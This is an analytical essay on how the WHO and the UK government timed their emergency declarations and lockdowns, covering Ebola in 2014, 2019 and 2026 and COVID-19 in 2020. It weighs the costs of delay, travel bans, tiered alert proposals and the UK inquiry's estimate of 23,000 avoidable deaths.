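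None of these criteria sets a case count, death rate or probability at which an outbreak becomes extraordinary, whereas the influenza phases of 2009 depended on counting countries and regions. The vagueness has a good reason, since a case count that suited influenza would be useless for Ebola. But it also means that two committees can look at similar facts, reach opposite findings and both claim to have followed the rule. The questions for governments have the same weakness. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, concluded that more prescriptive criteria, and training for the people who report, could improve results.

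Under the criteria, however, an event needs only to pose a *risk* to other countries and *potentially* require a joint response, so the Director-General doesn't have to wait until the disease has crossed a border or the affected country has lost control.

### West Africa, March to August 2014

The West African outbreak began in Guinea in December 2013, but nobody identified the virus until March. On 23 March 2014 the WHO announced the outbreak in two sentences on its website. The fullest account of the next four months comes from internal WHO documents obtained by the Associated Press and reported in CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*. A 25 March memo to the WHO's Africa director already listed most of what made the outbreak unusual. Guinea had never had an Ebola outbreak, health workers were dying, infections had been reported in Liberia and Sierra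 Leone, and the virus seemed to have reached Conakry, the capital.

By mid-April 2014 at least 100 people had died in Guinea. A WHO Ebola expert in Africa wrote to Geneva that "what we see is the tip of an iceberg" and asked for half a dozen experienced responders. Another WHO specialist, Pierre Formenty, found patients all over Conakry with no known link to other cases, which meant part of the epidemic was hidden. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity running treatment centres there, warned that Ebola was spiralling out of control. The WHO publicly contradicted MSF, and a WHO spokesman had told reporters in early April that this outbreak was no different from previous ones.

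Around the beginning of June the outbreak became the largest on record, passing the 2000 outbreak in Uganda, which had infected 425 people. On 4 June a WHO scientist told Sylvie Briand, who ran the department for epidemic diseases in Geneva, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring a global emergency. Briand replied the next day that a declaration would not help control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved. On 10 June she, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others sent a memo to Margaret Chan, who was still Director-General. They thought cases might soon appear in three more countries, but advised that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act".

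Guinea's government was already difficult to work with. It gave the WHO figures only for confirmed cases, not suspected or probable ones. Formenty wrote that the government did this to reassure foreigners working in the mining industry. A government spokesman later denied that Guinea had ever tried to hide the scale of the outbreak. WHO officials also worried that a declaration might interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca that October.

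On 30 July Joanne Liu, MSF's president, told Chan at a meeting in Geneva that she had the authority to call Ebola an emergency and needed to use it. The Emergency Committee first met on 6 and 7 August and found unanimously that the outbreak met all the conditions for a PHEIC, which Chan declared on 8 August. By then, according to WHO (2014), countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

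By June the outbreak had already outgrown every earlier Ebola outbreak, so officials could no longer fairly argue, as they could in March, that Ebola outbreaks had always stayed small. Reported cases then roughly quadrupled in the two months before the declaration, doubling about once a month, which made waiting dangerous. Waiting also brought little useful information, since the WHO's staff already knew that the virus was in three countries and that they were missing cases. The June memo is hard to reconcile with Chan's claim that the first sign of a possible global emergency came in late July, when an infected man flew from Liberia to Nigeria.

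The WHO also denied that politics had influenced the timing. A spokeswoman quoted in CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration* said the leaked documents had been misread. Briand defended the delay more convincingly. She accepted that the agency had made some wrong decisions but said that for a developing country an emergency declaration was "sort of a death warrant". If declaring an emergency would wreck the economies of three very poor countries, the cost–loss rule has to count that damage as a cost of declaring.

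How much an earlier declaration would have helped is uncertain. The WHO told the Associated Press that people often confuse the declaration with its operational response, which it said had begun in March. Bruce Aylward, its top Ebola official, said that people had reacted to the declaration by restricting travel instead of sending staff and money. But after the declaration, the United States ordered up to 3,000 troops to the region, Britain and France pledged to build clinics, and Cuba sent more than 400 health workers. Matthieu Kamwa, who had represented the WHO in Congo during an earlier Ebola outbreak, believed that a quicker alarm would have saved lives. More than nine-tenths of the deaths came after 8 August, so much of the harm was still preventable when Chan declared. This supports declaring even late, but it also shows that the help that followed came too slowly.

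### The 2015 panel

In March 2015, at the request of the WHO's Executive Board, Chan appointed outside experts to review the response. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the PHEIC. It concluded that the early months had lacked the independent and courageous decision-making required. Experienced staff had sent warnings, but these either did not reach senior leaders or did not convince them, and the organisation seemed to hope it could manage the crisis through good diplomacy.

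The panel attributed the delay to weak surveillance, families hiding cases, and groups that used different case definitions and would not share data. It also found that the WHO was reluctant to challenge governments, worried about their economies, and remembered being criticized for declaring a PHEIC over H1N1 influenza in 2009. Outcome bias can do this kind of damage. Fineberg's committee had cleared the WHO of wrongdoing in 2011, but the blame it received because the H1N1 pandemic was mild still made officials slower to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014.

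The panel's word "unjustifiable" probably owes little to hindsight, even though the panel wrote after some 11,000 people had died, because emails and memos from the time recorded both the danger and the reasons for not declaring an emergency. The panel also took into account that in 2014 the WHO was dealing with polio, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), avian influenza and the health effects of four major humanitarian crises. The WHO's outbreak department had shrunk by about a fifth the year before.

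Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) rightly criticised the panel for concentrating on the declaration and never explaining why Chan had not convened the Emergency Committee sooner. Chan had by then convened an emergency committee nine times over MERS without declaring a PHEIC, and those meetings kept governments informed and the disease on the agenda. A meeting on Ebola in April or June 2014 would have been a staged response, with little downside and no commitment to further action by the WHO. Fukuda and Briand's memo shows that they considered this step and feared it almost as much as a declaration.

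The panel made a similar but more formal proposal. A PHEIC either exists or does not, so the panel suggested an intermediate level of alert, an idea that came up again with COVID-19.

### Travel bans as a cost of declaring

The Regulations are meant to protect trade and travel as well as health, and in August 2014 the committee advised against any general ban on trade or travel. More than 40 countries, nearly a quarter of the WHO's members, nonetheless imposed restrictions that went beyond this advice, as WHO officials had feared. Very few told the WHO, and some of those it asked for a justification never gave one. The countries affected by Ebola lost trade and had trouble bringing in health workers and supplies.

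Barbara Stocking, who chaired the panel, said in CMAJ's *Global health response to crises needs reform* (2015) that such bans "frighten people out of declaring" and get in the way of a proper response. A government that expects punishment for reporting an outbreak will report it late, when it is larger and more frightening to its neighbours. The panel wanted insurance that would pay countries for some of their economic losses, and possibly sanctions against countries that impose unjustified bans.

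It is less clear how much the declaration itself contributes to such barriers. *Provoking Barriers*, an article on the 2014 outbreak, reports that close to a quarter of states imposed barriers against WHO advice in 2009 and again in 2014. It argues that declaring a PHEIC may make the problem worse so long as countries face no consequences for ignoring the WHO. That is plausible, since a declaration can alarm health ministers everywhere. But both episodes involved a frightening disease as well as a declaration, so these totals alone cannot separate the two effects. Some countries had also issued travel advice about West Africa before the declaration on 8 August. An official who delays a declaration to prevent travel bans may therefore get the bans anyway, a little later and with a larger epidemic.

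### Congo, 2018 to 2019

The next test came in August 2018, when Ebola broke out in North Kivu and Ituri, provinces in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Armed groups operated there and many residents distrusted the responders, but the WHO was otherwise much better placed than in 2014. It had an effective vaccine, which teams gave to each patient's contacts and to the contacts of those contacts, and Congo's government reported cases openly.

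The Emergency Committee met in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and each time advised against declaring a PHEIC. At its first two meetings, it judged that the risk of spread was high within the country and region but thought wider spread unlikely. MLO's *EVD in the DRC statement* (2019) reproduces the April advice, in which the committee expressed "deep concern" about rising transmission and the potential for spread to neighbouring countries.

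By the third meeting, on 14 June, a family had carried the disease into Uganda, and there had been 2,108 cases and 1,411 deaths in all. The committee now accepted that the event was extraordinary and risked spreading internationally. It still found that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria, because formal recommendations from the WHO would not improve the response.

Preben Aavitsland, the acting chair, said that evening in WHO's *Emergency Committee press conference* (2019) that there was "really nothing to be gained" and "potentially a lot to lose" from declaring a PHEIC. In his view, a declaration has only two real consequences, which are that the WHO may share information about an outbreak even if the affected country objects, and that it may issue temporary recommendations. Neither power was needed, because Congo and Uganda were already open about their cases and countries were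 already following the WHO's advice. But people might take a declaration to mean a global emergency, and airlines might then stop flying and neighbours close their borders.

The legal scholar David Fidler argued that the committee had applied tests that are not in the rule. The wording supports him. The third criterion is whether an event potentially requires a coordinated international response, and the WHO, the United Nations and several governments were already running one. The criterion does not mention whether a declaration would improve that response or how other countries might react. Annex 2 does include the risk of travel and trade restrictions, but as one reason for a government to notify the WHO, whereas the committee used it as a reason not to declare an emergency.

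The committee's defenders thought the critics were the ones stretching the rule. Many people wanted a declaration because the response was short of money. The WHO had received less than half of the $98 million it needed for February to July, and had cut back preparations in neighbouring countries. When a journalist asked Aavitsland why the committee did not use a PHEIC to raise funds, he said this would be "a misuse of the instrument", and that children and health workers dying of Ebola ought to be reason enough for donors to pay. Bedford, Enria and colleagues, members of a group that advises the WHO on infectious hazards, also defended the June decision. They warned that using a declaration to attract attention and resources could weaken the Regulations in sectors other than health, where governments care about trade.

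The June advice is easier to defend as a decision than as a reading of the law. Nobody doubted that the emergency was real, so the probability in the cost–loss rule was close to one, and the committee only had to judge whether declaring would do more good than harm. The epidemic was also growing slowly. Cases rose by about 19% between the June meeting and the next one in mid-July, whereas they had doubled in a similar time in the summer of 2014, so a month's delay did less harm in Congo. But if a declaration really had no benefit, more cases in the same region would not have changed that, and the committee did not say what would make a declaration useful.

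A month later, on 17 July, the committee found that the outbreak now met the conditions for a PHEIC, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one that day. Three days earlier, responders had confirmed a case in Goma, a provincial capital on the Rwandan border with an international airport, where 15,000 people crossed into Rwanda every day. Attackers had recently murdered two community health workers, and transmission had picked up again in the city of Beni. By the time of the declaration, there had been 2,512 cases and more than 1,600 deaths.

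WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019) gives the reasons for the July declaration, which differ less from June's than one would expect. The single patient in Goma had not infected anyone there, and WHO still rated the risk as very high regionally and low globally. Much of the new advice, on border screening, mapping people's movements, vaccination and approving experimental drugs, repeated what the committee had recommended in June. The most noticeable change concerned funding. In June the committee had deplored the lack of funds but refused to treat it as grounds for declaring an emergency. In July it listed the world's failure to provide adequate resources among its concerns, just before finding that a coordinated response was required. The committee seems to have changed its view of what a declaration is for at least as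 much as its view of the outbreak.

This time the committee openly advised that no country should close its borders or restrict travel or trade, because bans push people towards unmonitored crossings and make the disease more likely to spread. It could have given the same warning alongside a declaration in June. The PHEIC lasted until 26 June 2020, by which time the outbreak had killed more than 2,200 people.

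Tedros followed the committee's advice throughout. In June he told reporters that it "has decided for a third time" that the outbreak was not a PHEIC, although under the Regulations the decision was his. The committee does not vote, but discusses a draft statement until its members agree, so outsiders could not tell whether members had been closely divided in June. Aavitsland would say only that they had expressed differing views.

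### Sixty-six statements

The Congo decisions can be compared with those on other outbreaks. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) examined all 66 statements that such committees had issued since the Regulations took effect in 2007. These covered nine events, from the 2009 influenza pandemic to the first weeks of COVID-19, and a third of the statements were about polio. The study recorded which of the three criteria each statement cited, in what words, and what other considerations it mentioned. It found that committees often did not explain which criteria an event had met, and that they gave weight to similar facts in one outbreak and not in another.

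| Criterion | Facts that counted towards it | Similar facts that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary event | H1N1 influenza and Zika, partly because so little was known about the viruses | MERS and COVID-19, both caused by new and poorly understood viruses |
| Risk through international spread | Polio, where the pilgrimage to Mecca added to the risk | MERS, where committees did not count the same pilgrimage |
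| Coordinated international response | H1N1, polio and Ebola in West Africa, where the event needed coordination | A smaller Congo Ebola outbreak in 2018, where the existing response seemed good enough |

The sharpest contrast is between Zika and yellow fever. In February 2016 a committee recommended a PHEIC over clusters of neurological disorders linked to Zika. According to Mullen and colleagues, its first statement did not explicitly find that any of the three criteria was met, though 25 countries in the Americas had reported the virus. Later that year another committee acknowledged that yellow fever threatened other countries and called for more international support. That comes close to finding two of the three criteria met, but the committee advised against a PHEIC.

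Committees also disagreed about whether a disease must already have spread between countries or only pose a risk of doing so. The Regulations require only a risk. Mullen and colleagues point out that waiting for a disease to cross a border would defeat the purpose of rules designed to prevent that.

The study covers only what committees published, leaving out their discussions and press conferences. In June 2019, for example, Aavitsland's answers to journalists revealed far more about the committee's fears than its statement did. Mullen and colleagues reply that the public should not have to depend on which questions journalists ask. Some committees may have reasoned more consistently than they wrote, but that does not help a government trying to work out the threshold from the record.

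They mainly recommend that each statement go through all three criteria and give the evidence for and against each one. They also want committees to have legal advice and to stop considering politics and trade, leaving the WHO to deal with unjustified travel bans separately. These changes would make it much easier to see why a committee had advised against a declaration. But the bans would still do harm, and someone would still have to weigh that harm before declaring an emergency. The Director-General is the natural person to do this, and would then have to be willing to depart from the committee's advice. Committees have explained their use of the criteria in more detail since COVID-19, though they still apply them unevenly.

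Countries have not adopted the intermediate alert in the form the 2015 panel proposed. Their 2024 amendments to the Regulations added a level above the PHEIC instead of below it. The World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) define a "pandemic emergency" as a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that, among other things, has spread widely or is at high risk of doing so. This definition also depends on judgement. The changes took effect in September 2025. In May 2026, Tedros declared a PHEIC over another Ebola outbreak, this time before any committee had met.

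## COVID-19 in early 2020: a divided committee and a late lockdown

The WHO declared a PHEIC over COVID-19 a month after it first heard of the outbreak, much sooner than it had for Ebola. Even so, reviewers have argued over the last eight days of that delay. The Emergency Committee split evenly when it met on 22 January 2020, and Tedros, still the Director-General, did not declare until 30 January. Most governments did little in February, although the WHO had already raised its highest alarm. In Britain, the argument is over a delay of similar length, the week before the government ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

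### Eight days in January

On 31 December 2019, the WHO learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. It did not know whether the cause, soon identified as a new coronavirus, spread from person to person. According to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), the agency kept warning that such spread was possible but reported no definitive evidence of it. On 19 January, its regional office tweeted that there was evidence of limited spread between people, and the next day Chinese experts confirmed person-to-person spread on national television. By 21 January, according to WHO (2020), countries had reported 314 cases, including 16 health workers, and six deaths.

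A small WHO team visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January. According to the WHO timeline, the team concluded that people were infecting each other but that more investigation was needed to understand how much. The Emergency Committee met by teleconference on 22 January. Its members disagreed, and the committee advised against declaring a PHEIC for the time being. China then announced that it was closing Wuhan's public transport, and Tedros asked the committee to meet again the following day.

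Chinese officials told the committee on 23 January that there had been 557 cases and 17 deaths, according to the committee's statement in WHO (2020). The statement gives the share of cases that were fatal as 4%, but it is 3%. A quarter of the confirmed cases were severe. Wuhan had fourth-generation cases, so chains of infection there were already several people long, and other parts of China had second-generation cases. A preliminary estimate was that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others, and an outbreak grows when that number is above 1.

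Good Morning America reports that the 15 members were equally divided. Several thought it too early to declare a PHEIC "given its restrictive and binary nature", and the committee offered to meet again in about ten days. The Star's *WHO says 'too early' to declare outbreak in China a global emergency* (2020) quotes Tedros telling reporters that the committee was divided, as it had been the day before, and that he was not declaring an emergency that day. He called the outbreak an emergency in China that had not yet become a global one. The decision was his, and half his advisers would have supported him in declaring an emergency, but in practice the even split had the same effect as advice to wait.

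Over the next week the numbers rose very fast, as the WHO's *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) and its earlier issues show.

| Date in January 2020 | Confirmed cases worldwide | Cases outside China |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 314 | 4 |
| 23 | 581 | 10 |
| 26 | 2,014 | 29 |
| 27 | 2,798 | 37 |
| 30 | 7,818 | 82 |

Between 25 and 26 January, the WHO (2020) count rose by 694, or more than half. In the week from 23 January, confirmed cases took an average of just under two days to double. The virus was probably spreading more slowly than that, because part of the rise came from laboratories catching up with people who were already ill. China still had 12,167 suspected cases on 30 January. The committee's estimate of contagiousness is a better guide to how much the outbreak could grow during a delay. Assuming, for illustration, that each round of infection takes a week, an outbreak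 would grow about 1.5-fold in eight days at the low end of that estimate and nearly threefold at the high end.

The WHO also misreported its own risk assessment that week. Its experts had assessed the risk as very high in China and high globally, but its bulletins of 23, 24 and 25 January gave the global risk as moderate. The WHO acknowledged the error in a footnote.

### What had changed by the 30th

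On 23 January, every patient outside mainland China had travelled to Wuhan, according to WHO (2020). When the committee met again a week later, the outbreak had grown and there was new evidence that the virus was spreading between people outside China. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020) records 83 cases in 18 other countries, including seven patients who had never been to China, and person-to-person transmission in three of those countries. Tedros had also visited Beijing between the meetings. The committee now agreed that the outbreak met the criteria for a PHEIC, and he declared one the same day.

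The statement does not address the criteria one by one, a fault Mullen and colleagues found in many other statements. It contains an unusual amount of praise for China. The committee asked people to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China", which suggests that members still expected governments to take a PHEIC as a rebuke. The committee advised against any restrictions on travel or trade.

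The rule requires only a risk of international spread, so the WHO did not have to wait for any of this evidence. By 22 January, air travellers had already carried a virus that passed between people to three other countries. The members who wanted to wait already had information that made the new evidence likely. If each patient in Wuhan infected more than one other person, some patients abroad would eventually do so too.

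The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which Tedros set up in 2020 at the request of the WHO's member states, carried out the fullest review of the decision. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the panel. Its main report, *COVID-19* (2021), similarly finds that the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January. The reasoning is a little loose, because the criteria listed just before this finding are the Annex 2 questions for governments, not the definition of a PHEIC, but the finding also holds under the definition.

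The Panel's larger complaint was about the burden of proof. Until 20 January the WHO described the evidence as it stood, which was inconclusive. The Panel thought it should have told countries to assume that a new respiratory virus was spreading between people unless the evidence specifically indicated otherwise. This is a fairly strong form of the precautionary principle, and it would produce false alarms, since some animal viruses infect people but don't spread between them. How much a false alarm matters depends on how countries respond. Masks for hospital staff and wider testing are cheap, and a WHO that had recommended both in early January would have lost little if the virus had stopped spreading. The case for the assumption is weaker if it leads governments to close their borders.

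Reviewers who know that millions died are badly placed to judge the eight-day wait. The Panel acknowledged the "radical uncertainty" of the early weeks. *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, a journal article based on the Panel's chronology, concludes only "with the benefit of hindsight", according to a summary by the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, that the WHO took too little precaution in declaring the PHEIC. The committee's own record is stronger evidence against the wait, because half its members favoured declaring on 23 January, without hindsight.

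### The lost month

On 30 January the committee said countries could still interrupt the spread with strong measures to find and isolate cases, trace contacts and keep people apart. On 4 February Tedros told the WHO's Executive Board of 20,471 confirmed cases in China and 176 in 24 other countries. By the end of February 53 countries had confirmed cases, and a week later 93 did.

A few governments had acted before the declaration. Thailand activated its emergency operations centre by 4 January, Viet Nam's deputy prime minister ordered an action plan on 16 January, and Singapore set up a task force of several ministries on 22 January, a day before its first case. Most others waited until the virus was spreading widely at home. Italy reported its first cases on 31 January and imposed strict national measures on 10 March. The United States declared a national emergency on 13 March, and its epidemic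 had been doubling every 2.68 days by then.

The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and gave two reasons for it. First, governments did not grasp how serious the threat was or know how to respond. Second, while the consequences were uncertain, "wait and see" seemed less damaging than acting. Testing rules encouraged this second mistake. Many countries tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been to Wuhan, so they found cases only among travellers, which made it look as though the virus was not spreading locally. In the terms of the cost–loss rule, governments assumed that waiting would cause no loss because they were not measuring the loss.

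A declaration on 22 January probably would not have changed this by much. The Panel itself conceded that, given how little countries did, the world might still have ended up in the same place (Medical Xpress, 2021). The timing of the responses also suggests this. The governments that acted early did so before any declaration, many of them with memories of SARS, a related coronavirus that spread in 2003. The governments that acted late ignored the declaration for five or six weeks, and it is hard to see why they would have heeded the same announcement eight days sooner. An earlier PHEIC might have persuaded a few governments that were already close to acting, and even that could have helped against a virus that multiplies this quickly, but nobody has shown that it would have persuaded them.

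The Panel also found that countries which took precautions early did much better. This is plausible, but the Panel reached it by comparing 28 countries, chosen to include those with the best, worst and median death rates, and looking for what the successful ones had in common. That method can easily credit early action with results that were due to geography or experience. New Zealand did not lock down until 25 March, later than Italy, and was still among the successes, though it had far less virus in the country when it acted.

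### One alarm or several

Governments responded more to the word "pandemic" than to the PHEIC declaration. On 11 March, with 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, Tedros said that COVID-19 could be characterised as a pandemic, and within days much of the world was closing schools and borders. The word had no legal force because the International Health Regulations did not then define it. Clift (2020) notes in *Coronavirus* that the PHEIC was the highest level of alert that the WHO was obliged to declare. Many people did not know that the PHEIC, declared six weeks earlier, was the higher alert.

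The committee's own division led it to ask the WHO in January to consider an intermediate level of alert, as the 2015 Ebola panel had. It repeated the request when it recommended the PHEIC. Without an intermediate level, a member who thinks the situation serious but not yet proven has to choose between the highest alarm and none, and on 23 January half the committee chose none. Both halves could presumably have agreed on an intermediate alert that day.

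One proposal would split the PHEIC into three levels. Level 1 would cover a dangerous outbreak in a single country that might spread abroad, level 2 would cover imported cases and limited spread in several countries, and level 3 would cover large clusters and continuing local transmission in many countries. Under this scheme, COVID-19 would have been at level 1 by 22 January and at or near level 2 by 30 January. The WHO could have declared a level 1 emergency before the virus spread abroad, without having to claim that it already had.

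Clare Wenham, a global health scholar at the London School of Economics, and colleagues argued against traffic-light schemes of this kind in the *Lancet* in 2021, partly because of how such systems had performed in other fields. America's colour-coded terrorism alert, for example, had five levels and ran from 2002 to 2011, but the national level never fell to either of the lowest two. Officials had little to gain from lowering it, and people could not tell what to do differently at orange. The WHO's influenza phases, which Fineberg's committee had found too complicated, were also a tiered alarm.

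A committee under political pressure may also settle on an amber level because nobody objects to it, and stay there for weeks in which it would otherwise have had to declare an emergency. Governments that did nothing after a PHEIC seem unlikely to act quickly on a milder warning. The WHO already publishes graded risk assessments, and it misreported the global one for three days in a critical week.

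These are good reasons to doubt that a middle alert level would have fixed the response in February. They are less persuasive about January, when the experts could not agree to issue any warning. An amber alert that only urged concern would have added very little, but one tied to particular cheap steps, such as testing every unexplained pneumonia and checking stocks of protective equipment, would have given health ministries something to do while the committee decided.

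During the negotiations over the 2024 amendments, governments considered an "early action alert" below the PHEIC and dropped it. For the "pandemic emergency", the level they added above it instead, the disease behind the PHEIC must meet four conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
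- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving whole governments and societies.

The change took effect on 19 September 2025, except in countries that rejected it, including the United States. It gives legal standing to the word "pandemic", which finally prompted governments to act in March 2020. A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions, so a Director-General would not have to wait for hospitals to fill, and could arguably have declared a pandemic emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January. But committees have read "risk" inconsistently, and may do so again under the new wording. The new level also makes an ordinary PHEIC the second-highest alarm, so when one is declared, governments may reasonably wonder why it was not the higher one, and may delay acting.

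### Britain's last week before lockdown

Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a statutory public inquiry led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, found that the British government also lost the month of February. Ministers and officials failed to appreciate the scale of the threat, and "misleading assurances" from the health department and a general belief that the country was well prepared made this worse. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* quotes the inquiry's report on political decisions, published on 20 November 2025, as judging the response "too little, too late".

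According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March that the true number of cases was several times higher than previously estimated, and that the existing approach risked overwhelming the health service. On 16 March the government advised people to isolate if they had symptoms, quarantine whole households and avoid unnecessary contact. On 23 March it made staying at home compulsory.

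The week mattered because of the doubling time, the number of days in which infections double. On 16 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told the public that without drastic action cases could double every five or six days. At six days, infections grow about 2.2-fold in a week. By 23 March the government's scientific advisers had corrected their estimate to about three days, which means fivefold growth in a week. A hospital system at one-eighth of its capacity is three doublings from being full, so it would fill in 18 days with a six-day doubling time and in nine days with a three-day one.

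Hospital figures also lag behind infections. Suppose patients are admitted twelve days after infection on average. By the time a patient is admitted, the number of new infections per day will have grown fourfold if it doubles every six days, or sixteenfold if it doubles every three. Ministers who relied on hospital figures were therefore seeing the epidemic as it had been about twelve days earlier, when it was much smaller.

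The same lag undermines the natural defence of the delay, that ministers were giving voluntary measures a chance to work. On these figures, advice issued on 16 March would not have affected admissions until about 28 March, so the government could not have known after one week whether the advice was enough. After two weeks it would have had some evidence, but if the advice had done little, the epidemic would have doubled perhaps four more times by then. A government can choose to wait that long, but it should not think of the wait as a short pause to gather evidence.

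### Twenty-three thousand deaths

The inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by about 23,000. That figure, which became the headline, rests on evidence from Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, and on a paper by Edward Knock and colleagues there. They fitted a model of transmission in care homes and the wider community to regional data on England's epidemic, then ran it again with the restrictions starting earlier. Deaths in the model fell by 48%, and the inquiry applied that percentage to the actual death toll.

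The paper is less precise than the headline. Knock and colleagues estimated 48,600 first-wave deaths with the real dates and 25,600 with the earlier ones, but the 95% interval for the second estimate was 15,900 to 38,400. Even if the model's assumptions were right, the earlier dates could have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, quickly complained that the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The Office for Statistics Regulation made a narrower version of this complaint in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. It objected to the executive summary's claim that modelling "has established" that deaths would have fallen by 48%, because no model can establish that.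 The letter does not dispute the inquiry's conclusion about timing.

The regulator's second objection was that the summary described the effect of imposing a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March, when the model had changed more than the lockdown date. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that it had moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier. In the modelled England, people begin keeping apart on 9 March and the lockdown follows on the 16th. The 23,000 deaths are therefore the estimated effect of taking both steps a week late, and nobody can tell from this figure how many were due to the date of the lockdown alone.

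By rough arithmetic, the number of deaths avoided could depend heavily on whether all the measures come a week earlier or only the lockdown does. If they all do, the country avoids a week of unrestrained growth, which at a three-day doubling time means an epidemic a fifth of the size and around 80% fewer deaths. If only the lockdown moves, the country avoids the week from 16 to 23 March, when the advice had already slowed the virus. If the doubling time had lengthened to seven days by then, deaths would fall by half. The model's 48% is closer to the second result, although Ferguson says it represents the first case. Something else in the model must have reduced the saving. Perhaps its early growth was slower than a doubling every three days, or perhaps outbreaks in care homes depended less on the date of the lockdown. In either case, a reader cannot check the 48% with simple arithmetic, and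 nothing in the executive summary indicated this.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive, pointed out that the full report says "estimated" and "could have", and promised stricter checks on statistics in future summaries. He also argued that Hallett's finding rested on the whole of the evidence rather than on one model, which is fair up to a point. allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*, by a witness critical of lockdowns, agrees that most witnesses thought the lockdown should have come a week earlier, while Matt Hancock, then health secretary, preferred three weeks. But most of them gave their evidence years later, knowing how the first wave had ended, so their agreement is not independent of hindsight. On the two sets of measures, Connah answered that the paper had not made this clear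 and that it did not change the position. It does change what the number means, even if the conclusion about timing still holds.

Other critics thought the inquiry had counted the benefits of lockdown but not its harms. UnHerd (2025) calls this neglect "inexcusable" and cites economists who think that the lost schooling, lost income and isolation far outweighed the benefits. The cost–loss rule does need to include those harms, but they bear mainly on whether to lock down at all, and the inquiry's finding about the week's delay assumes a lockdown. If infections halve every two weeks under lockdown, a country that locks down with half as many infections needs two fewer weeks of lockdown to reach the same low level. For a government that was going to lock down anyway, doing so earlier would probably have been safer and also reduced the harm from the lockdown itself.

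The inquiry and some of its critics disagree less than the headlines suggested about whether the UK had to lock down at all. Hallett, in *Module 2 Report*, holds that the four UK governments had no choice by 23 March, but only because of their own acts and omissions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* adds that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advisory restrictions had come before 16 March. The witness writing for allAfrica agrees that it was avoidable. The inquiry's summary includes no model estimating how likely that was. Avoiding lockdown would have required ministers to ask people to stay apart in early March or before, when the official case count was still small and many people would have seen voluntary measures as an overreaction.

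## Ebola in 2026: an emergency declared before the committee met

In May 2026 the WHO declared a PHEIC over Ebola two days after the Congolese government announced an outbreak. The WHO had taken more than eleven months to declare one for the outbreak that began in 2018. In 2026 the delay came before the announcement. The virus spread unnoticed for weeks because the laboratory nearest the patients used a test that could not detect it.

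### A negative test

In mid-April, deaths in north-eastern Congo led health officials to suspect Ebola and take samples, according to Michigan Public (2026). The laboratory in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province, tested the first of them on 30 April. It used GeneXpert, an automated machine that searches a sample for a virus's genetic material, and found no Ebola. More samples about two weeks later gave the same result. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Akande, Bright and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 negative samples from the Rwampara health zone alone.

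The GeneXpert machine had worked as designed. Several species of virus cause Ebola disease, and the machine's cartridge detects only the Zaire species, which caused 15 of Congo's 16 earlier outbreaks. The virus in Ituri was Bundibugyo, a species first identified in Uganda in 2007 that had last appeared in Congo in 2012. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains that most Ebola tests for use outside large laboratories date from Zaire outbreaks. GeneXpert machines run only their manufacturer's cartridges, so nobody else could adapt the machines already in place. Tests for Bundibugyo existed, but samples had to go to Kinshasa for them.

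Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who directs Congo's national biomedical research institute (INRB), told Reuters, in a report carried by MyJoyOnline, that the Bunia laboratory set the samples aside after the negative result when it should have sent them on to Kinshasa. He said that when samples finally reached Kinshasa, they were at 17°C instead of 4°C, and the quantities were so small that INRB could run only a few tests.

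Meanwhile there was other evidence of something like Ebola. WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) reports that the agency received an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining town where four health workers had died within four days. In *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (2026), Health Policy Watch columnist Mukesh Kapila argues that such a cluster is the classic sign of a viral haemorrhagic fever, because malaria and typhoid mostly kill patients rather than the staff treating them. Kapila was writing in September, after the cause was known, but the same sign had appeared in outbreaks in 1976, 1995 and 2000. On 14 May INRB found an Ebola virus other than Zaire in 8 of 13 samples. It identified Bundibugyo the next day, and the government declared an outbreak.

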